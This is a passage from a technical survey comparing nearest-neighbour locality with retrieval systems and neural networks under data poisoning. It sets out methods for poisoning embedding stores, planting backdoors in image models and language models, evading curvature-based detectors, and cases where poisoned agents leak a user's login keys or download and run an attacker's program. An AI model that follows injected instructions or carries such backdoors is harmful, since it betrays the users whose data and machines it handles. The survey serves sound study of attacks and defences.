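Locality should protect such a system well. A store may hold millions of items, and each should come up only for queries on its own subject. An item drawn at random from the same source as the $n$ others would rank first for an expected $1/(n+1)$ of queries, by the symmetry argument for Voronoi cells, even if queries are very unlike stored items. Malicious text written without regard to the encoder does no better. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added such text to 11 standard document collections in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, and realistic queries never retrieved it. But an attacker who can run the encoder on trial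 items can see where each one lands and adjust it.

### Similarity and vector length

Most systems rank items by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query $q$ and an item $v$:

$$\cos(q,v)=\frac{q\cdot v}{\|q\|\,\|v\|}.$$

If we rescale every embedding to length 1, then $\|q-v\|^2=2-2\cos(q,v)$. The item with the highest cosine is therefore the nearest neighbour in Euclidean distance, so every result for 1-NN on a sphere also applies to cosine search.

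Other systems use the inner product $q\cdot v$ without rescaling. Since

$$-2\,q\cdot v=\|q-v\|^2-\|v\|^2-\|q\|^2$$

and $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every item, this amounts to ranking items by squared distance minus their own squared length. Long vectors get a head start.

In this example, the two clean items are $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, and a poison item $p$ points halfway between them. The table shows the range of query directions, out of 360°, for which $p$ ranks first.

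| Length of $p$ | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 45° |
| 1.41 | 90° | 45° |
| 2.83 | 143° | 45° |
| 14.1 | 174° | 45° |

At length 2.83, $p$ is the vector $(2,2)$. The query $(1,0)$ is identical to $a$, but it scores 1 with $a$ and 2 with $p$. Under Euclidean distance, the same $p$ would never rank first for a query of length 1, because it is too far away. Under the inner product, a long enough vector ranks first for almost every query within 90° of its direction. If all queries point roughly the same way, a single item can rank first for all of them.

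### Poisoned passages in text search

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested five text encoders whose embeddings are compared by inner product. A single passage injected into a collection of 2.7 million reached Contriever's top 20 for 84.2% of unseen questions, and one injected into a collection of 8.8 million did so for 75.2%. With the other four encoders, a single passage reached the top 20 for at most 2.4% of questions.

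The attack on Contriever succeeded mostly because the poison passages had much longer embedding vectors than ordinary text. With 50 of these passages in the smaller collection, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of questions. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of every embedding, this fell to 0.6%, while the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. Switching to cosine similarity stopped the attack entirely but lowered that share to 49.8%. The poison passages in these tests were not designed to work under the cap.

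In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) ran a stronger attack on nine encoders, five of which use cosine similarity. Their attacker had full access to the encoder but could not read the collection of 8.8 million passages.

| Target | Poison passages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | First place every time, on all nine encoders |
| Unseen questions on one subject | 10 | Top ten for over half of questions on six encoders |
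| Unseen questions on any subject | 1 | Top ten for about 0% of questions |
| Unseen questions on any subject | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of questions on most encoders |

As with 1-NN, one poison item has little effect overall but can capture a chosen target. Encoders that use inner products were generally more vulnerable. Contriever was so much more vulnerable than the rest that results from attacks on it alone are a poor guide to text search.

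An attacker who knows the question in advance can also succeed easily with few privileges. In Chang and colleagues' study, the attacker could only submit text to the encoder, read the resulting embeddings, and add one item to the collection. The system retrieved that item for its target question almost every time, across 11 collections and eight encoders, including some commercial ones. With one commercial provider, the attack cost as little as $0.21 per question.

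### One image for 21,000 captions

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of long vectors, but an item can still be central. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied search across media, where a caption retrieves an image by cosine similarity. They used 25,000 captions, five per photograph, to search 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO dataset. The attacker had access to the encoder (ImageBind) and a sample of 100 captions, and slightly altered one image.

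The altered image ranked first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions over 100 repetitions. If all images ranked first equally often, each would do so for five captions. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102. With three other encoders, the altered image ranked first for 62% to 98% of captions.

The attack reduced the share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share for which it ranked in the top ten barely fell, from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single poison item can take only one of the ten places.

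Two properties of the embeddings explain why one item could win so often. One is that captions crowd together. Let $\bar q$ be the mean of a large number of query embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_m$, each of length 1. Their average cosine with the direction of the mean is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m q_i\cdot\frac{\bar q}{\|\bar q\|}=\|\bar q\|,$$

and $\|\bar q\|^2$ is the average cosine between two queries. Two random captions have an average cosine of 0.219, so their average cosine with the centre should be about $\sqrt{0.219}=0.47$. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. The centre is thus much more similar to a typical caption than another caption is.

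Images and captions also occupy separate regions. The average cosine between a caption and its own photograph is only 0.311, an angle of about 72°. The altered image averaged 0.392, or about 67°, so it ranked above the correct photograph most of the time. This resembles a trigger in an unused direction, where the poison point is nearest because all the clean points are far from the query.

Hubs were much weaker when both the queries and the stored items were images. In a store of 200 bird photographs, the altered image ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder. In the weakest case, it ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

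The hubs' success also depended on what the attacker knew about the queries. Hubs made from another dataset's video captions ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, but hubs made from descriptions of birds did so for only 4.8%. Knowing the encoder mattered even more. An attacker with access only to other encoders reached about 77% if one of them was closely related to the target, and at most 0.2% otherwise. An attacker who could only submit inputs to the target encoder reached 0.7% to 5%, even with 100,000 submissions.

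Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, found a similar divide in systems that search screenshots of document pages. An attacker with full access to the models could use one poisoned page to disrupt answers to queries in general. The systems resisted this attack when the attacker lacked full access, but attacks on chosen queries could still succeed.

These results count only partly against 1-NN. The altered image is returned for a query only when it is the most similar item, so Premise 1 of the argument from locality still holds. Premise 2 fails, largely because of the encoder. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, so the image could still show an advertisement, for example. A change this small would hardly affect which images are nearest in pixel space, but it moved the image's embedding close to those of the captions.

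### Larger databases

Zhang and colleagues' store was small. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, studied databases of millions of items and generalised the threshold for Gaussian data to embeddings that vary more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal directions, the effective dimension is

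$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if all the variances are equal, and 10 if only ten directions vary, all equally. They prove that the mean of the stored items is closer to a typical item than any other item is, provided $d_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds a multiple of $\log n$ and no single direction dominates. They derive a similar condition for cosine similarity.

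Ben-Tov and Sharif found that unevenly spread embeddings are easier to attack, whereas Li and colleagues' condition makes them harder to attack, because the two works measure different kinds of unevenness. Ben-Tov and Sharif measure whether random texts have similar embeddings, which happens when all embeddings share a common direction, and a poison item can point that way. Li and colleagues measure how the embeddings vary around their mean. If they vary much in only a few directions, the effective dimension is low and the clean items cover the space better. An encoder's embeddings can both share a common direction and have a low effective dimension.

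On real text embeddings, the mean was often the nearest neighbour in small databases, but less often as databases grew towards 100,000 items. Documents form clusters by topic, and the overall mean may lie far from all of them. Li and colleagues therefore placed poison items at the centres of thousands of clusters, adding up to 1% of the database. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the poison items took 68% to 77% of top-ten results, depending on the encoder. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, they took 30% to 55%.

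A random 1% of items would take about 1% of the places, so each poison item had up to 77 times an equal share, compared with over 4,000 times for the single hub among the MS COCO photographs. The poisoning result is evidence of a serious attack but not of what one point can do, because 1% of the HotpotQA collection is about 52,000 items. The attacker also wrote embeddings directly into the database, which someone who can only submit text cannot do.

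Attackers did not always need access to the database. Using only the same encoder and public questions from other datasets, the attack filled more than 30% of the top-ten places on 10 of 14 collections, and 98% on one. It was weak on the other four, where queries and documents had nearly the same distribution of embeddings. As with captions and photographs, a gap between the embeddings of queries and stored items makes poisoning easier.

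### Corrections and detectors

Methods that reduce natural hubness also work against some hubs made by attackers. Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which lowers the score of any item that is very similar to many queries in a reference set. The general-purpose hub's share of first places fell from 85.1% to zero, and the correct photograph's share recovered to 49.7%. The system has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds an item, and with a faster version, the hub returned to the top ten for 45% of captions.

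The correction was much less effective against hubs aimed at one subject. For captions in a targeted cluster, such as those about outdoor adventure, the hub still ranked first 95.3% of the time, down from 100%. Such a hub is similar to few of the reference queries, so the correction hardly affects it.

Li and colleagues compared several defences on HotpotQA with Contriever embeddings. The attack in this table had full access to the database.

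| Defence | Poison in top ten | Search recall |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 83% | 86% |
| Subtracting the mean, then rescaling to length 1 | 2% | 59% |
| noHub, a method that rearranges embeddings to avoid hubs | 1% | 5% |
| Deleting items that come up unusually often | 7% | 96% |

Without a defence, poisoned items held 77% of the places. Deletion was the best compromise, but it failed against the attacker who used public questions, whose share fell only from 93% to 92%. It failed because the defence counted how often items came up when stored documents were used as queries, while that attacker's items were near real questions.

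*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that runs thousands of sample queries and scores each item by how often it appears in the results and how highly it ranks. The scanner also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item come from many unrelated topics. The researchers planted ten general-purpose hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Nine of the ten highest-scoring items were planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

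Hubs aimed at one subject were again harder to find. In a test with ten of these planted hubs and 15 harmless general hubs, the harmless ones filled all ten places on the review list. The scan found every planted hub when it used only queries on the targeted subject, but a defender using this method must guess the subject or scan every subject in turn.

Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages to estimate the false-alarm rate. All scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. The two groups come from different collections, so the gap may be narrower within a single database. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the scanner, and they acknowledge that items with low retrieval rates may escape it. The extreme case is a passage aimed at a single question, which need not be retrieved more often than an ordinary passage.

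### From retrieval to the answer

In 1-NN the nearest point determines the prediction, but a language model's answer may not reflect a retrieved passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten poisoned passages to a chat application that searched the Harry Potter novels. The system retrieved at least one of them for 65% of test questions about the main character, and its answers became negative about him for 35%.

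Even the measured size of these effects depends on what counts as a successful attack. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one poisoned passage in its context. The attacker's false answer appeared in 60 of the replies, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it. Some replies mention the false answer only to dispute it, and studies that search for matching words count these as successful attacks. With a defence called TrustRAG, the false answer still appeared in 60 replies, but only 11 endorsed it.

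The other retrieved passages act somewhat like the clean voters in k-NN. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) measures how often an attacker who adapts to a defended system gets the desired answer as more of the five retrieved passages are poisoned. The last column shows what a k-NN vote would do if all the clean passages agreed.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Defended RAG system | k-NN vote |
|---|---|---|
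| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

Poisoned items sometimes change the language model's answer when they are a minority of those retrieved, and sometimes fail to change it when they are a majority. Because there is no sharp threshold, the certificates for k-NN do not apply to the model's answers.

A single poisoned document is less effective when there are more clean ones. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the success rate of one poisoned document fell from 78% to 63% as the number of documents with the correct answer rose from one to five. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that attacks with one document per question became less successful as the collection grew, because more documents competed for the same places in the search results.

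But a passage, unlike a label, can contain instructions, and a model that follows them may disregard the other passages. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, a user asked a system of several AI agents to summarise emails on a common topic. A single poisoned email led the underlying model, GPT-4o, to send the user's private login keys to the attacker in over 80% of trials, although the mailbox held many legitimate emails on the same topic.

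## Whether neural networks behave like local predictors

A nearest-neighbour rule stores its training examples, so anyone can check which of them decided a prediction. A neural network stores only weights, all of which it uses for every input. Training usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent, which takes one or a few examples at a time and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error on those examples. Each shift can change the prediction for any input, as in a linear classifier, but in practice the changes are often concentrated on inputs similar to those examples.

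### Updates that mostly affect similar inputs

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally elastic if an update on one example changes predictions for similar inputs much more than for dissimilar ones. Let $w$ be the weights before an update on example $x$, and $w^+$ the weights afterwards. For another input $x'$, they measure

$$S(x,x')=\frac{|f(x',w^+)-f(x',w)|}{|f(x,w^+)-f(x,w)|},$$

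which is close to zero if the update hardly affected $x'$.

The units in a ReLU network output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. In tests of these networks on two synthetic datasets, the correlation between $S$ and the distance from $x$ to $x'$ was −0.97 and −0.92. For linear networks of the same size, it was only −0.48 and −0.14.

The evidence from real images is mixed. He and Su gave two kinds of digit the same label, trained a network to separate them from other digits, and then grouped the images by how strongly an update on one affected the network's prediction for another. With a convolutional network, this separated 5s from 9s, which shared a label, with 97.6% accuracy. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best result with a ReLU network was between 54% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training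 of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that the preference for related inputs appears very early in training, well before the network reaches its final accuracy.

He and Su also connect local elasticity with memorisation. Networks can fit completely random labels, as 1-NN can, and this would be easier if learning one label left most others undisturbed. But fitting a single odd label doesn't prove that its effects are local. $S$ doesn't prove this either, because it describes one update, while the effect of a poison point depends on all of training.

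For a wide two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights, He and Su derive

$$S(x,x')\approx\frac{|x\cdot x'+1|}{\|x\|^2+1}\times(\text{share of the units active at }x\text{ that are also active at }x').$$

A linear network has the first factor but not the second. Suppose $x$ has length 1. For another input of length 1 at right angles to $x$, the ratio is one half in the linear network and one third in the ReLU network, so the ReLU units confine the update only slightly. For the input $10x$ the ratio is about 4.3, so an update on $x$ changes the prediction at $10x$ over four times as much as at $x$.

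### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, extends this calculation from one update to the whole of training. A small update on $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$ in proportion to the inner product of two gradients, which describe how each prediction responds to small changes in the weights. As the width of the network goes to infinity, this inner product approaches a fixed function of the two inputs:

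$$K(x,x')=\lim_{\text{width}\to\infty}\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)\big\rangle,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the random initial weights. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, summarise why this matters. In a sufficiently wide network, under suitable assumptions, the weights barely move during training and the kernel stays almost constant. Training with squared loss then gives the same predictor as kernel regression with $K$ and no penalty. They caution that it is unclear whether state-of-the-art networks operate in this regime.

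For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\|x\|\,\|x'\|\,\kappa(\cos\theta),\qquad \kappa(u)=\frac{2u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. The distance between them does not appear. The table compares this kernel with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 for $x=(1,0)$ and $x'=(1,t)$, which are a distance $t$ apart.

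| Distance $t$ | ReLU NTK | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 4.25 | $2\times10^{-22}$ |
| 100 | 32.8 | below $10^{-2000}$ |

The lengths appear because a ReLU unit's output is proportional to its input while the unit is active. Doubling an input doubles the output of every unit and the network's prediction.

A large kernel value doesn't guarantee a large influence, because in the formula for adding one point to kernel ridge regression, the denominator includes the poison point's kernel value with itself, which also grows if the attacker makes the poison point longer. Lengthening the test input, however, affects only the numerator. Since $K(sx,x')=s\,K(x,x')$ for any $s>0$, a poison point that raises the prediction at $x$ by 0.1 raises it at $20x$ by 2. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect would shrink toward zero as the test input got longer. Peinemann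 and colleagues prove that one poison point can plant a backdoor in a ReLU network, likewise using a trigger that adds a multiple of the poison point to the input.

The NTK is more like a local kernel when every input has length 1. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for such inputs, the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms can represent the same functions as the Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-x'\|}$, which does decay with distance. On 90 small datasets, average accuracy was 82.0% with the NTK and 81.1% with the Laplace kernel. Most users scale each feature separately instead of scaling each input to length 1, and the NTK is then unbounded.

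Even on the sphere, the matching Laplace kernel can be very wide. For a three-layer network, Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that a Laplace kernel with a length scale of about 6.3, over three times the sphere's diameter, closely matches the network's kernel near a given point. This Laplace kernel still has 73% of its peak value at the opposite side of the sphere. Regression on dense clean data shrinks the region each point affects, but the kernel is still far from the small-bandwidth case. Geifman and colleagues found that deeper networks have more sharply peaked kernels.

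### Few-shot backdoors

Hayase and Oh used the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to design backdoor attacks with very few poison images. They note that regression with a Laplace kernel approaches 1-NN as the bandwidth shrinks, and call 1-NN "naturally robust against few-shot backdoor attacks". They conjecture that neural networks lack this robustness because the NTK gives distant points more influence.

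Their toy example has clean points at $(x,1,0)$ with label 1 and at $(x,-1,0)$ with label −1, for every whole number $x$ from −100 to 100. The trigger adds 1 to the third coordinate, which is 0 in all the clean data. With the Laplace kernel, the best single poison point flips only one triggered input. With the NTK, a poison point at $(0,-1,0.000001)$ with label 1 flips them all.

The NTK attack creates a steep slope in the prediction. The poison point is a millionth of a unit from a clean point with the opposite label, and regression without a penalty must fit both, so the prediction rises by 2 over that distance. With the NTK, the slope extends along the whole line of data, so the trigger moves every input up the slope. With the Laplace kernel, the slope has a negligible effect for $|x|$ above 10. A complexity penalty should weaken the attack, because a regressor that need not fit both labels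 exactly can avoid the steep slope.

1-NN resists poisoning in this example only because the trigger is short. As on the line of eleven points, one poison point captures the triggered inputs within about one trigger length of its base, so a trigger slightly longer than 100 would capture them all. Poisoning 1-NN here therefore takes a much longer trigger than poisoning the NTK.

Hayase and Oh then attacked networks trained to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10 photographs, using a pattern of faint stripes as the trigger. The table gives the share of truck images with these stripes that the model labelled as deer. "Kernel model" means regression with the gradients of a trained network, and "ordinary poison" means truck images with the stripes added and the label changed to deer.

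| Poison images | Kernel model, designed poison | Network, designed poison | Network, ordinary poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Without poison, the stripes alone fooled the network 5.5% of the time. One designed image therefore took over the kernel model but had only a small effect on the network. The infinite-width kernel was even less useful for designing attacks on the network. Ten images designed with it fooled the network 23.1% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those designed with the trained network's kernel.

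The NTK and the Laplace kernel both reached 93% accuracy on clean data, so clean accuracy did not reflect the difference in how they responded to poisoning. Under the NTK, one poison image was enough to give all the triggered training images the attacker's label, while ten poison images did this to only 11% of them under the Laplace kernel.

The result also depended heavily on how the network was trained, so there is no single answer for neural networks as a class, or even for one architecture. When ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, was trained from scratch on two classes of ImageNet photographs, one designed poison image made it assign the attacker's label to all 50 triggered test images, and one ordinary poison image made it do so for 46% of them. When ConvNeXt started from pre-trained weights, one designed image had no effect, and three made it assign the attacker's label to 60% of the triggered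 images.

### Poison that leaves no steep slope

Some detectors look for input directions in which a model's error changes unusually fast, since a backdoor often makes the model very sensitive to its trigger. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, shows how a backdoor can escape such a detector, using kernel ridge regression as a model of wide networks. The attacker places $m$ poison points with label $y_t$ close together at $\zeta$, where clean data have little effect on the prediction. At a triggered input $x_0$, the prediction changes by

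$$\Delta f(x_0)=k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m},$$

for a Gaussian kernel with length scale $\ell$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per training example. If $r$ is the distance from $x_0$ to $\zeta$, the squared slope that the poison creates there is

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,\bigl(\Delta f(x_0)\bigr)^2.$$

Granziol calls the case where $r$ is much smaller than $\ell$ the near-clone regime. The poison has almost its full effect there, but the slope tends to zero because a Gaussian bump is flat at its top. Suppose $\ell=1$, $y_t=1$ and the last fraction in the formula for $\Delta f$ is 0.9. At $r=1$, the poison changes the prediction by 0.55 and the squared slope is 0.30. At $r=0.1$, the change rises to 0.90, while the squared slope falls to 0.008. The detector checks for a spike in the largest curvature of the error with respect to the input, and for squared error this slope produces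 that spike.

In Hayase and Oh's attack, the poison is nearly identical to a clean input with a different label, which makes the slope steep. In Granziol's regime, the poison is nearly identical to the triggered test input, and the attack works by ordinary locality. The proof covers clusters of poison points and a Gaussian kernel, which, unlike the ReLU NTK, does not grow with the length of the input vectors.

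Granziol's experiments with deep networks suggest how a similar situation can arise in practice. In the last layer before the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the average features of the nine other classes were between 5.1 and 6.2 from those of the attacker's chosen class without the trigger, and between 1.1 and 1.8 with it. The trigger hardly changed the images in pixel space, but the network had learned features that placed the triggered images near the attacker's class. Across the experiments, attacks began to succeed at poison rates too low for the trigger to be visible in the curvature.

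Granziol's defence penalises steep slopes during training. In one test with 2% poison, a strong penalty cut the attack's success rate to 6.6%, with 75.2% accuracy on clean images. But training five times as long raised accuracy to 79.1% and the attack's success rate to 70.7%, which weakens the paper's claim to have produced networks immune to poisoning.

### One image beside a target in feature space

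In transfer learning, a user takes a network that someone else has trained, keeps its feature layers fixed and trains only a new final layer. Ali Shafahi and colleagues published a targeted attack on this arrangement in 2018. The attacker starts with a harmless image $b$ and alters it slightly so that its features are close to those of the target $t$. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the attacker looks for the $x$ that minimises

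$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\|x-b\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ controls how much the image may change. The poison image still looks like $b$ and keeps the correct label for $b$, so the attack is clean-label. Once the final layer fits the poison image, it tends to give the same label to the target, whose features are almost identical. Peinemann and colleagues cite a success rate of 100% for this attack on transfer learning, with one poison image for each target.

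This attack is the feature-space version of placing a poison point at $x^*$ under 1-NN. It exploits locality, since the poison needs to affect only inputs with nearly the same features. It also depends on the features staying fixed, because retraining the whole network can separate the poison image from the target. As with the hubs in image retrieval, an attacker who doesn't know the feature layers can't reliably place the image.

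A user can try to filter out such poison with k-NN, by removing training images whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours in feature space. A single poison image beside a typical target would stand out, because nearly all its neighbours belong to the target's true class. Several poison images beside the same target could defeat the filter, just as they can change the result of any k-NN vote.

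The filter also needs features that the poison hasn't influenced. In Granziol's poisoned network, triggered images lay close to genuine examples of the attacker's class, so their false labels would match their neighbours' labels.

### A near-constant number of documents

Language models learn from vast collections of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether larger collections dilute a backdoor. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise.

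The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

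In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that language models' predictions of clean text worsened roughly as a power of the poison rate $\varepsilon$. They prove that this power is generally 2 for smooth models near a well-defined optimum. One poisoned example among $n$ would then cause damage of order $1/n^2$, less than the $1/n$ of 1-NN, even without locality. This result assumes that the kind of poison stays the same as $n$ grows, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes a single point more extreme as the dataset gets larger. The powers they measured in language models were not whole numbers. They hypothesize that this is because training ends before the model has settled in directions where its error changes very slowly.

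### What a fixed count says about locality

A purely local predictor can also be poisoned by a fixed number of points, so the fixed count of 250 does not refute the idea that networks are local. Under k-NN with $k=499$, an attacker who adds 250 copies of a poison point in an unused direction controls the prediction for every input with a long enough trigger, however much clean data the user adds. Granziol's formula gives a similar result for a Gaussian kernel. The poison has half its maximum effect when $m=n\lambda$, so if the total penalty $n\lambda$ stays at 10 as the dataset grows, ten poison points are always enough to reach half the maximum effect.

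A rare trigger phrase acts much like an unused direction. Clean documents don't contain it, so they provide little evidence against the attacker's rule, and adding more of them doesn't help much. The finding therefore shows that a small share of poisoned documents doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show how far each document's influence extends or that one document is enough. Measuring one document's influence would require training with and without it and comparing predictions across many inputs.

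Souly and colleagues' tests with similar but incorrect triggers come closer to testing locality. Models in the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments nearly always behaved normally when given these triggers, so the poison's effect was narrow. A narrow effect need not be local, because a model can respond to one exact phrase in texts that otherwise have nothing in common.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), including poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Some of the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change, stating that a certain kind of file path should lead to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The agents later ran this command when a user's request contained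 such a path, even one that never appeared in the poison, but they never ran it on a standard set of requests without the trigger.

The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a request produced the command when 0.1% of the training text was poisoned this way.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
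| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models saw the same amount of text, so the increase comes from model size. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would still work with more clean text. The largest model sometimes ran the command even at a poison rate of 0.0005%. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

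For most of these models, prose descriptions of the rule worked better than imitation conversations, although the conversations looked more like the agent's eventual inputs. A predictor that compared texts by wording or format would have been influenced more by the conversations. If these models are local at all, they use a measure of distance learned during training, partly from the poisoned documents.
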